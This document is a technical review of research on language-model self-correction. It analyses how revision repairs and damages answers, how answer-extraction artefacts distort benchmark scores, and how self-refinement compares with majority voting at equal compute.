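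Kamoi and colleagues accept the fifth study, chain of verification (CoVe), as a real success on an unusually suitable task. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major work had shown successful self-correction by prompting alone on general tasks under fair conditions. They selected well-known papers, so their list doesn't show what share of all studies had these flaws. It also predates reasoning models.

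### A first answer without reasoning

Revision can also look useful because the model gave its first answer without reasoning, as may have happened with GPT-4o on the Game of 24.

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) separated these cases with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. They varied whether the first prompt asked for reasoning and whether the model, when reviewing its answer, gave its verdict before or after its reasons.

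| First answer | Order within the review | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.92 | 76.00 |
| With reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.92 | 76.49 |
| Without reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.35 | 74.77 |
| Without reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.35 | 75.92 |

When the model first answered without reasoning and then reviewed that answer by giving reasons before a verdict, accuracy rose to 75.92%, the same as with a single chain of thought. Accuracy fell when the verdict came first, with the model judging its answer before it had done any reasoning.

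The differences are tiny, however. A gap of 0.57 points is seven of the 1,221 questions, and reasoning barely helps GPT-3.5 on this set. The experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect can get. It could be much larger on maths problems, where writing out the steps matters more.

The same doubt applies to some newer gains. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) first asked for only a short answer or an option letter on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. In the revision prompt, they added that the model could think step by step. They checked that their revision prompts contained no new information about the task, but permission to reason can help a model even without such information. The doubt doesn't apply to their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because they asked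 for reasoning in both prompts there.

### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Many benchmarks rely on a program that searches each reply for a final answer, often after an agreed marker. If the program finds nothing, it marks the reply wrong, even if the reasoning led to the right result. An answer can be missed because the model reached its token limit before writing the marker, or because it copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. Revision seems to help if these failures are less common in revised answers than in first ones, and to do harm if they are more common.

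Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in score into three parts:

- **Content change.** Among questions where the program can read both answers, this counts those that went from wrong to right, minus those that went from right to wrong.
- **Format recovery.** The program couldn't read the first answer, but it can read the revised one, which is right.
- **Format loss.** The first answer was readable and right, but the program can't read the revised one.

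With each part expressed as a share of all questions,

total change = content change + format recovery − format loss.

The equation is exact. A question on which neither answer is readable counts as wrong both times, so it adds nothing to the change.

In one of their experiments, a model with 2 billion parameters answered 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. After revision, it had 24 more correct answers, a gain of 8.0 points. Format recovery added 32 correct answers and format loss removed 1. Where both answers were readable, there were a net 7 fewer correct answers after revision, so the score rose even though the readable answers had become slightly worse.

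Chen and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at four sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 4 at 12 billion, on maths, programming, multiple-choice and trivia questions. Each model wrote a chain of thought, then reviewed it up to twice, with instructions to fix any errors and otherwise keep the answer. The largest gains were almost all format recovery. For example, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gained 14.5 points on MMLU and 10.3 on MATH, but its content change was below one point on both.

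Changing the prompts could reverse the result. The first prompts had placeholders that models sometimes copied, and the review instruction encouraged long new solutions that hit the token limit. Chen and colleagues then added worked examples, shortened the review and raised the token limits. They ran eight combinations of model and question set with both setups. One question set was ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions. The figures are changes in percentage points, and "format" means recovery minus loss.

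| Model size and question set | Early prompts: total | Early prompts: format | Repaired prompts: total | Repaired prompts: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8B, MMLU | 0.0 | −0.7 | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| 2B, ARC | −13.7 | −13.3 | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 | −12.3 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
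| 4B, ARC | +8.0 | +5.8 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

Three losses turned into gains, and one small gain turned into a loss. Formatting explains most, but not all, of these swings. With the early prompts, the 2-billion-parameter model lost 21.3 points on GSM8K, and 9 of those points came from readable answers that got worse. The early multiple-choice figures may also be inaccurate, because the program sometimes extracted a stray letter from the reasoning as the answer.

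New prompts can change a model's reasoning as well as its formatting, so Chen and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They took the models' existing text, from both before and after revision, and appended a short phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):". They then let the models generate only the valid options or, for GSM8K, digits and number punctuation. This made every answer readable without any new reasoning.

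If formatting caused the gap between the total change and the content change, the new total should be closer to the content change. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the new total closed 55% to 85% of the gap, with a median of 71%. In two combinations with fewer unreadable answers, it closed the gap completely. The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3.

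It isn't clear where the remaining gain comes from. Revision may have corrected some unreadable first answers that were also wrong in substance. The appended phrase is also a new prompt, and it may affect the answer a little. The content change is an imperfect measure of reasoning, even though the arithmetic is exact, because it only covers questions with two readable answers, and revision itself affects which questions those are. Chen and colleagues developed the method after seeing their first results, and they tested only one model at each size.

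Five more experiments tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. Revision seemed to add 8.0 to 27.5 points, but the content change was exactly zero in all five. The program couldn't read 22% to 49% of the first answers, so these results mostly show how large the artefact can get. They are weak evidence about whether strong models can correct their own reasoning.

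One gain reported by Liu and colleagues may have a similar cause. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K after revision, while the 3-billion-parameter version started at 85.2%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at grade-school maths, so its first answers may often have been unreadable or skipped the reasoning.

### Could unreadable answers explain the earlier losses?

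Unreadable answers could explain some of the small losses in earlier studies, but probably not most of the large ones. Chen and colleagues found a small false loss when they ran a published prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 fell from 89.5% to 88.2% on GSM8K, although the change due to the content of its answers was a gain of half a point. The prompt required the final answer to stand between two pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses to mark headings, so the scoring program sometimes misread the reply.

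Of the results Huang and colleagues report, GPT-3.5's drop on GSM8K is the one that unreadable final replies could most easily explain. The net loss was so small that one such reply in about 80 could cause it. But they did specify an answer format in both the first and last prompts, which should have limited the number of unreadable replies.

Liu and colleagues later ran the same prompts at temperature 0, and GPT-3.5's GSM8K score rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.2%. The larger losses were more robust. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 94.5% to 89.5% on GSM8K and from 84.1% to 73.6% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score also fell, but only to 66.3%, compared with the 38.1% that Huang and colleagues had measured after one round. Temperature, the model release or answer extraction could each have contributed to that difference, so the direction of the original loss is more reliable than its exact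 size.

Missing answer markers can't explain every loss, because printed replies also show models abandoning readable, correct answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked where to find a snake in tall grass and first chooses "field". When told to find problems, it notes that snakes live in other places too and switches to "tropical forest". A missing marker also can't explain why GPT-4 rejected almost all of its correct graph colourings in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues.

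*MatSciBench* (2025) tested self-correction on materials-science questions. Across five non-reasoning models, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. The paper attributes 3.3% of the losses and 3.5% of the gains to answer extraction, or about 11 answers lost and 8 gained. Extraction therefore accounts for only about 3 of the net loss of 109 answers.

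## How repairs and damage add up over rounds

Once prompts and formatting are ruled out as causes, revision changes a score by repairing some wrong answers and damaging some right ones. The same repair and damage rates can raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's, because the strong model starts with more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair.

### One round of revision

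Let p be the share of questions that a model gets right before revision. If the damage rate is d, a share 1 − d of those right answers survives. If the repair rate is c, revision also adds a share c of the remaining 1 − p. So

new accuracy = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c,

and the change in accuracy is (1 − p)c − pd. This is exact for any set of questions scored before and after revision, because it only counts answers.

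Suppose a round of refinement repairs 30% of wrong answers (c) and damages 10% of right ones (d). A model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 loses 8 of them and repairs 6 of its 20 wrong ones, so it falls to 78. A model that starts with 60 loses 6 and repairs 12 of 40, so it rises to 66.

Accuracy rises when (1 − p)c is greater than pd. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)d gives the break-even condition:

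c/d > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that a first answer is right, which rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that the odds are 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. The table below applies the example's rates to different starting accuracies.

| Accuracy before | p/(1 − p) | Accuracy after, with c = 30% and d = 10% | Repair rate needed to break even at d = 10% |
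|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 66% | 15% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 30% |
| 80% | 4 | 78% | 40% |
| 90% | 9 | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 19 | 87% | impossible |

A model that starts with 95% accuracy and corrects all its errors would still lose accuracy if it also changed more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones.

The scores before and after revision limit the possible repair and damage rates but don't determine them. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after one round. Reitich calculates that revision damaged between 8 and 17 right answers, since the net loss was 8 and at most 9 answers could have been repaired. The damage rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, while the repair rate could have been anything from zero to 100%. With 191 answers right at the start, any damage rate above 4.7% lowers the score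 even if every wrong answer is repaired.

### Measured rates

Measuring the rates directly requires tracking each answer, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did for 11 models in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. They call 1 − d the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". Their revision prompt repeated the question after the model's answer, without asking for criticism. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K. The last column, c/(c + d), is the starting accuracy at which a model with those rates would break even, found by setting the change in accuracy to zero and solving for p.

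| Model | Accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 64.9 → 63.7 | 19.0% | 12.1% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 → 78.1 | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 → 84.0 | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7 → 92.7 | 48.1% | 2.7% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9 → 92.4 | 14.5% | 0.6% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 92.1 | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same break-even accuracy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo starts below it and gains 2.7 points, while GPT-4 Turbo starts above it and loses 1.5. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell even though it damaged a smaller share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

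Self-refinement can still help a model that starts with high accuracy. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B both start above 90% and gain a little, Llama because it repairs nearly half of its errors and Qwen because it hardly ever damages a right answer.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found an even larger contrast among 29 open models. Llama 3.1 70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, repaired 122 of 349 wrong answers (35%) and damaged 159 of 2,921 right ones (5%). Llama 3.1 8B, on GSM8K, repaired 381 of 1,089 wrong answers (35%) and damaged 44 of 230 right ones (19%). The larger model damaged a smaller share of its right answers, yet its accuracy fell 1.1 points while the smaller model's rose 25.5.

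However, the smaller model started at 17%, which is suspiciously low. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the older Llama 3 8B scored 71% on the same questions. The first answers in Zhang's run may have lacked reasoning or been cut off by the token limit, in which case much of the gain came from starting with poor answers. With a 35% repair rate and a 19% damage rate, a model that started at 71% would have lost about 3 points.

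Strong models may face a second disadvantage if their remaining errors are harder to fix. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox". According to the summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), strong models fix a smaller share of their mistakes than weak models do because their remaining mistakes are more deeply rooted. Yang and colleagues' repair rates only partly support this. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 72B repaired 7.5% of its errors and Qwen 2.5 7B repaired 14.5%, but Llama 3 70B repaired a slightly larger share than Llama 3 8B.

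### Many rounds

In a second round, the revised answers take the place of the first ones. If the rates stay the same and a_t is the accuracy after t rounds, then

a_{t+1} = a_t(1 − d) + (1 − a_t)c = c + (1 − c − d)a_t.

Accuracy stops changing when a round damages as many answers as it repairs. That happens at

L = c/(c + d),

which is also the break-even accuracy. Subtracting L from both sides of the equation for a_{t+1} shows that each round multiplies the distance from L by 1 − c − d. After t rounds,

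a_t − L = (1 − c − d)^t (a_0 − L).

With c = 30% and d = 10%, L is 75%, and each round leaves 60% of the remaining distance.

| Round | Starting at 80% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 76.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 71.8 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 75.4 | 73.8 |

The model that starts at 80% is most accurate on its first answers. As long as c + d is below 1, its accuracy falls every round towards L, which is 75%, and stays above it. If c + d were above 1, accuracy would alternate between above and below L, but the swings would shrink each round, so it would never return to 80%.

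Individual answers keep changing even after the score settles. If the score settles at 75%, then for every 100 answers, each round of revision damages 7.5 of the 75 right ones and repairs 7.5 of the 25 wrong ones.

The accuracy limit depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the speed at which accuracy approaches it depends on their sum. A model with c = 3% and d = 1% would also end at 75%, but it would take about 17 rounds to cover half the distance to that limit. In the GSM8K results above, Llama 3 8B covers 53% of the remaining distance per round, while Qwen 2.5 7B covers 15%.

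If something prevents all damage, d is zero and L is 100%. A model that starts at 80% and repairs 30% of its errors per round reaches 86% after one round and 97% after five. This is why extra rounds always look worthwhile in experiments that use oracle labels.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the multi-round formula and compared it with real runs. They estimated the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round, predicted the rest of the curve, and then ran five rounds. They ran only some of the 64 planned combinations of eight models and eight question sets because of the cost. They report that the predicted curves closely match the measured ones, but they show this only in plots and give no measure of the error. The starting point and first round fit largely by construction, so rounds two to five are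 the main test of the formula.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B planted answers, so that its starting accuracy was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value from every start, which means it fell even when all the planted answers were correct.

They call L an upper bound, but it is one only if the model starts below it. When they changed the revision prompt to "Are you sure?", Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point. They write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high. That conclusion is too strong, because each limit applies only to one combination of model, prompt and question set. With the ordinary prompt, Llama 3 8B's limit on GSM8K was 13 points above its first score.

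Liu and Meng (2026) independently reached the same break-even condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* and tested newer models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for o4-mini, and fell for all the other models, including GPT-5. A damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

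That threshold doesn't hold for every model. Llama 3 8B gained 7 points with a damage rate of 8.3%. But a threshold near 0.5% is about what the break-even condition predicts for a model that starts at 95% accuracy and repairs a tenth of its errors.

Liu and Meng also deliberately lowered GPT-4o-mini's damage rate, from 2% to zero, with a prompt that had the model verify its answer first. A loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. If the 2% is a constant rate per round, a 6.2-point loss takes at least four rounds to build up, so damage that looks negligible in one round can matter over several. Removing the damage only brought the model back to about where it started, and a real gain would have required more repairs.

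### When the rates change

The one-round equation is always true, but the multi-round formula holds only if c and d stay constant across rounds. Yang and colleagues found that they did for Llama 3 8B, but c and d could change for several reasons.

Questions differ in difficulty, so the repair rate can fall after the first round. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and never damages an answer. Of its 40 errors, 12 are slips that it fixes in the first round, and 28 are problems that it can't solve. It has repaired 30% of its errors and reached 72. The formula then predicts 80 after the second round and eventually 100, but the model stays at 72 because it can't solve any of the remaining problems.

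Reitich measured how much a change in difficulty can matter, using arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. Mistral answered each problem, then answered it again after reading a solution by another model, Llama 3.2. Rates pooled over all levels predicted the accuracy of the second answers with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same. When all the problems came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. This isn't self-refinement, because Mistral read another model's solutions, but pooled rates would cause the same problem in self-refinement.

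The stopping rule can also change the rates of repair and damage. In many loops, an answer leaves the loop as soon as the model approves it. The right answers that remain are increasingly those the model fails to recognise as right, which are also the most at risk of being changed to wrong ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, over successive rounds, models got worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop.

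In other cases, nearly all of the improvement or loss comes in the first round. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised answers to multiple-choice maths questions up to five times. Constant rates can produce this pattern only if c + d is close to 1. Otherwise, the models must have mostly stopped changing their answers after that round.

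The formula also assumes that only the latest answer matters. Yang and colleagues ensured this by leaving earlier answers out of the prompt. The original Self-Refine loop includes the whole history in every rewrite prompt, so a model could treat an answer it has kept through three critiques differently from a new one.

Changing the prompt changes both rates, usually in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested three revision prompts with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. The last two columns follow from the rates and the starting accuracy of 71.0%.

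| Revision prompt | Repair rate | Damage rate | Accuracy after one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% | 84% |
| Encourage confidence | 32.9% | 6.5% | 75.9% | 84% |
| Encourage criticism | 47.9% | 22.3% | 69.1% | 68% |

The prompt for criticism repaired slightly more errors than the plain prompt but damaged nearly three times as many right answers. Encouraging confidence reduced the damage but prevented so many repairs that the limit hardly changed. Zhang compared five revision prompts on 11 models using the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and stronger instructions to switch answers added more damage than repairs.

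### Can revision help without new information?

The equations don't explain why repair rates are so often low. One explanation is that the model has no new information when it revises. Huang and colleagues suggest that a good model with a good prompt already gives the best answer it can, so further prompting is as likely to distract it as to help. Tao and colleagues go further, arguing that revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer.

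In its strongest form, the argument concerns an ideal reasoner who knows the question X and everything stored in the model's weights, W. The entropy H(Y | X, W) measures how uncertain the right answer Y still is to this reasoner. The model produces its drafts and critiques, A, from X, W and random sampling. The ideal reasoner could have produced the same kind of text, so reading it adds nothing:

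H(Y | X, W, A) = H(Y | X, W).

More rounds don't help, because each one just adds to A. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by assuming that the same blind spots cause a model's errors and its failure to notice them. Under that assumption, the blind spots limit how much self-critique can reveal about correctness, no matter how many rounds there are. For example, if a model misunderstands percentages, approving a wrong percentage ten times is little better evidence that it is correct than approving it once.

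Tao and colleagues compared their version of revision with answering again without seeing the draft, ten times each. On the multiple-choice maths questions, four of five models showed no significant difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised (80.9% against 82.9%). If revision were just another attempt, we would expect no difference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q on each independent attempt. The probability that the first answer is wrong and the second repairs it is (1 − q)q, which equals the probability that the first is right and the second damages it. Many answers may therefore change while the expected score stays the same.

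Tao and colleagues report that revision never brought a significant gain, but their own results include one. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering again (p = 0.002). In a third task, rating film reviews, all five models became less accurate when revising. The draft can't have reduced the information available to them, because an ideal reasoner could always ignore it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of information gain restates accuracy on these tasks. Their results therefore show how well models use a draft, not how much anyone could learn from it.

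The main objection to the argument is that it would also imply that chain-of-thought prompting can't improve accuracy. The intermediate steps come from the same question and the same weights, with no outside evidence, yet they do make models more accurate. The number 391 determines its prime factors, so an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about them, but a real model still has to find them. If it writes down 17 × 23 and multiplies, it can confirm the answer without any new evidence. The model lacked computation, and a second pass can supply more of it.

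Some evidence suggests that computation matters in revision too. *S²R* (2025) compared two ways for Llama 3.1 8B to check its answers on MATH-500 without outside evidence. Solving the problem again gave the right verdict 80.1% of the time overall, compared with 65.7% for judging the existing solution. Solving again recognised more of the right first answers (87% against 77%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (67% against 78%). *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that words such as "But" and "However" can trigger a correction that a model would otherwise not make, although they contain no information about the error.

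The test by Tao and colleagues left little room for this kind of computation. Their prompts required the answer first and then a comment of one or two sentences, so most of the models had to answer before writing any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, didn't gain either. But it already scored about 95% on the maths questions, and at that accuracy even a small damage rate cancels most repairs.

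The information argument is much stronger for missing facts. If a model never learned where a politician was born, rereading won't supply the birthplace, and only a search or another outside source can. The argument doesn't rule out a gain on a maths problem, but the second pass has to do useful work that the first one didn't do.

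## Comparisons at equal compute

Even if a second pass helps, spending the same tokens on fresh attempts and taking a vote among their answers might help more. An equal-compute comparison tests this.

### How to build the comparison

Self-consistency can use any number of chains, so its results form a curve of accuracy against tokens. Self-refinement is worth its cost only if it lands above that curve. Mirzaei built the curve separately for each pairing of model and question set:

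1. The model writes 16 independent chains of thought for every question, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. To simulate a vote over N chains, a program draws N of the 16 at random, takes their most common answer and adds up their tokens. It does this 200 times for each of eight values of N from 1 to 16, and averages the results.
3. The competing method answers the same questions, and the program counts every token it generates.
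4. The program compares that method's accuracy with the curve at the same number of tokens, using a straight line between the two nearest values of N.

For example, the 7-billion-parameter model generates about 536 tokens per chain on MATH-500, and Self-Refine generates 2,627 per question, or about as many as 4.9 chains. Self-Refine is therefore compared with a point on the straight line between the scores for a four-chain vote and a six-chain vote. Because the real curve bends, this line runs slightly below it, which favours Self-Refine a little.

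The curve bends because extra votes add less and less. With the smallest model on GSM8K, accuracy is 70.1% for one chain, about 78% for six and 80.9% for 16. Chains from the same model tend to fail on the same questions, and Nguyen and colleagues express this as an effective number of votes. If ρ is the correlation between any two chains' votes, n chains are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 5 chains are worth 2.3 independent votes and 16 are worth 2.9, and no number of chains is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. A competing method therefore has its best chance at large budgets, where more votes add almost nothing.

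### Self-Refine against voting

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. Self-Refine ran for three rounds at temperature 0, so its first answer was the greedy chain of thought.

| Model and question set | One greedy chain | Self-Refine | Tokens, as a multiple of one chain | Vote at equal cost | Self-Refine minus vote (95% interval) |
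|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 6.1 | 78.3 | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 6.1 | 53.6 | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 4.9 | 88.1 | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 4.9 | 63.7 | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 4.7 | 92.3 | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4.8 | 73.0 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

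Self-Refine tied with one greedy chain in five settings and answered four fewer questions correctly in the sixth. Five exact ties would be unlikely if revision had corrected many wrong answers and spoiled many right ones, so the models probably kept nearly all their first answers. Self-Refine scored below voting because it used five or six times the tokens of one chain without raising the score, while voting gained 3.6 to 6.3 points with the same number of tokens.

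The intervals come from resampling the 150 questions 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. Both methods answer the same questions, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference.

Mirzaei also ran the single greedy chain and five other methods through the same comparison:

- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan before solving the problem.
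- **Reflexion:** the model retries when it judges its own answer wrong.
- **Forced Reflexion:** the model always retries three times.
- **Best-of-8:** the model picks one of eight sampled solutions.
- **Debate:** three copies of the model read each other's solutions and update their own.

The 36 comparisons cover seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, all on both question sets. With that many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so Mirzaei used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. He applied it within each pairing of model and question set and found no method significantly better than voting. Ten results were significantly worse, of which four came from forced Reflexion and three each from Self-Refine and best-of-8.

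In the strictest test, he applied the correction across all 36 comparisons, and only two results remained significant, neither of them for Self-Refine. On MATH-500, best-of-8 with the 3-billion-parameter model scored 14.1 points below the vote, and forced Reflexion with the 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.1 points below it.

The stronger evidence against Self-Refine is that all six differences are negative. If the two methods were equally good and the settings independent, all six would be negative about 1.6% of the time. The settings aren't fully independent, though, because all three models answered the same questions.

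### Limits of the evidence

Part of the gap on MATH-500 comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off some long solutions. Self-Refine gets a question wrong if its last rewrite has no final answer, while a vote only needs some of its chains to finish. Mirzaei repeated the comparison for the largest model on the 109 questions where every method and every chain gave a readable answer. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and fell just short of significance. Neither figure is clearly the better estimate, because dropping questions with unreadable answers also removes many of the hardest ones.

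The intervals also leave out some uncertainty because Mirzaei sampled each pool of chains only once. With 150 questions, the test can reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from one of the methods.

The models are small by the standards of late 2026, both question sets are maths, and each method had one configuration and one set of prompts. The results give little reason to expect the gap to close in larger models. On GSM8K, the gap shrinks from 6.3 to 4.7 to 3.6 points as the model grows, but voting also has less room to improve a model that already scores 89%. On MATH-500, the gap is the same for the largest model as for the smallest.

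Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends to reasoning models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared voting over separate solutions with up to eight rounds of sequential attempts on AIME 2025. Voting scored higher, especially for Qwen3 and for Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For sequential attempts, the plain instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems and improve its answer. AIME has only 30 questions, so small differences in score mean little.

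### Earlier comparisons

Mirzaei's experiment checked an older result. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that many elaborate prompting methods had looked good mainly because they used more compute than the methods they were compared with. They allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting input and output. Self-consistency could vote over 20 chains, debate used six agents for three rounds (18 calls), and Reflexion could make ten attempts with nine reflections between them.

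Self-consistency scored highest on four of the five main question sets and about the same as the other methods on HotpotQA. Reflexion scored lowest of the three methods. It beat self-consistency by a large margin when it used oracle labels to decide when to stop, but self-consistency had no access to those labels. Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions per set and gave no error bars. At 80% accuracy, a score from 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

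They also found an exception, Tree-of-Thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues only the promising ones. With GPT-4 on the Game of 24, this beat every other method by a wide margin even at equal budgets, because the others stopped improving early. Accuracy fell steeply when random choices replaced the ratings, so GPT-4's ratings helped. Yet Stechly and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gained nothing from criticising its finished answers to the same kind of puzzle. Perhaps it is easier to see that the remaining numbers can't make 24 than to repair a complete wrong answer. GPT-3.5, however, did much worse with Tree-of-Thoughts than with a simple vote.

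Huang and colleagues had made a similar comparison for debate, which resembles self-refinement except that each copy of the model revises its answer after reading the other copies' answers. Du and colleagues had earlier compared debate with a vote over only three answers, although three copies produce nine answers over two rounds of debate. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using the same number of answers for voting as for debate.

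| Answers generated | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate helped. But its second round added three answers without raising the score, while three more votes raised the voting score by 2.9 points. With this many questions, a gap of 5.2 points is too large to be due to chance. The comparison also favors debate, because it leaves out the compute used to read the other agents' answers.

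Programming allows a different comparison, because unit tests can identify a working program without a vote. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. In self-repair, the model saw the error message from a program that had failed its tests, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. Either method succeeded on a task if any of its programs passed all the tests.

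The result depended on how the budget was split between drafts and repairs. On 300 tasks from APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many different drafts and repaired each one once. Ten drafts with one repair each solved 5% more tasks than 20 programs written from scratch, while two drafts with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 such programs. The largest gain for GPT-4 was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on APPS as a whole, and only with many drafts, but it gained up to 34% on the hardest problems.

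The error messages in this self-repair are external feedback, so it isn't intrinsic self-correction. Even with that feedback, repair often did no better than starting again. Olausson and colleagues think the main obstacle was the model's explanation of its own bugs. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

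### Refining several answers before voting

Refinement and voting can also be used together. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per question, refined each one four times and took a vote over the results. In each refinement, the model continued or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it. They compared this method with a vote over eight unrefined solutions, using four open models and five sets of maths problems.

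| Model | Vote over 8 | Refine 8, then vote | Estimated compute, as a multiple of the plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 44.6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 25.7 | 34 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 29.5 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 24.9 | 23 |

The scores are averages over the five sets. The last column is an estimate from the reported differences in compute, assuming that eight sampled solutions use eight times as much compute as one greedy solution. Refinement takes 104 model calls per question and the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions and not the total compute. They also divide each gain by the extra compute it took, but that doesn't show how accurate a vote would have been with as much compute as refinement.

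They argue that more votes wouldn't help much because new samples mostly repeat old lines of reasoning. On AIME 2024, the average number of distinct approaches per problem rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. That is a reasonable argument for trying something other than voting, but it can't replace a comparison with voting at equal compute.

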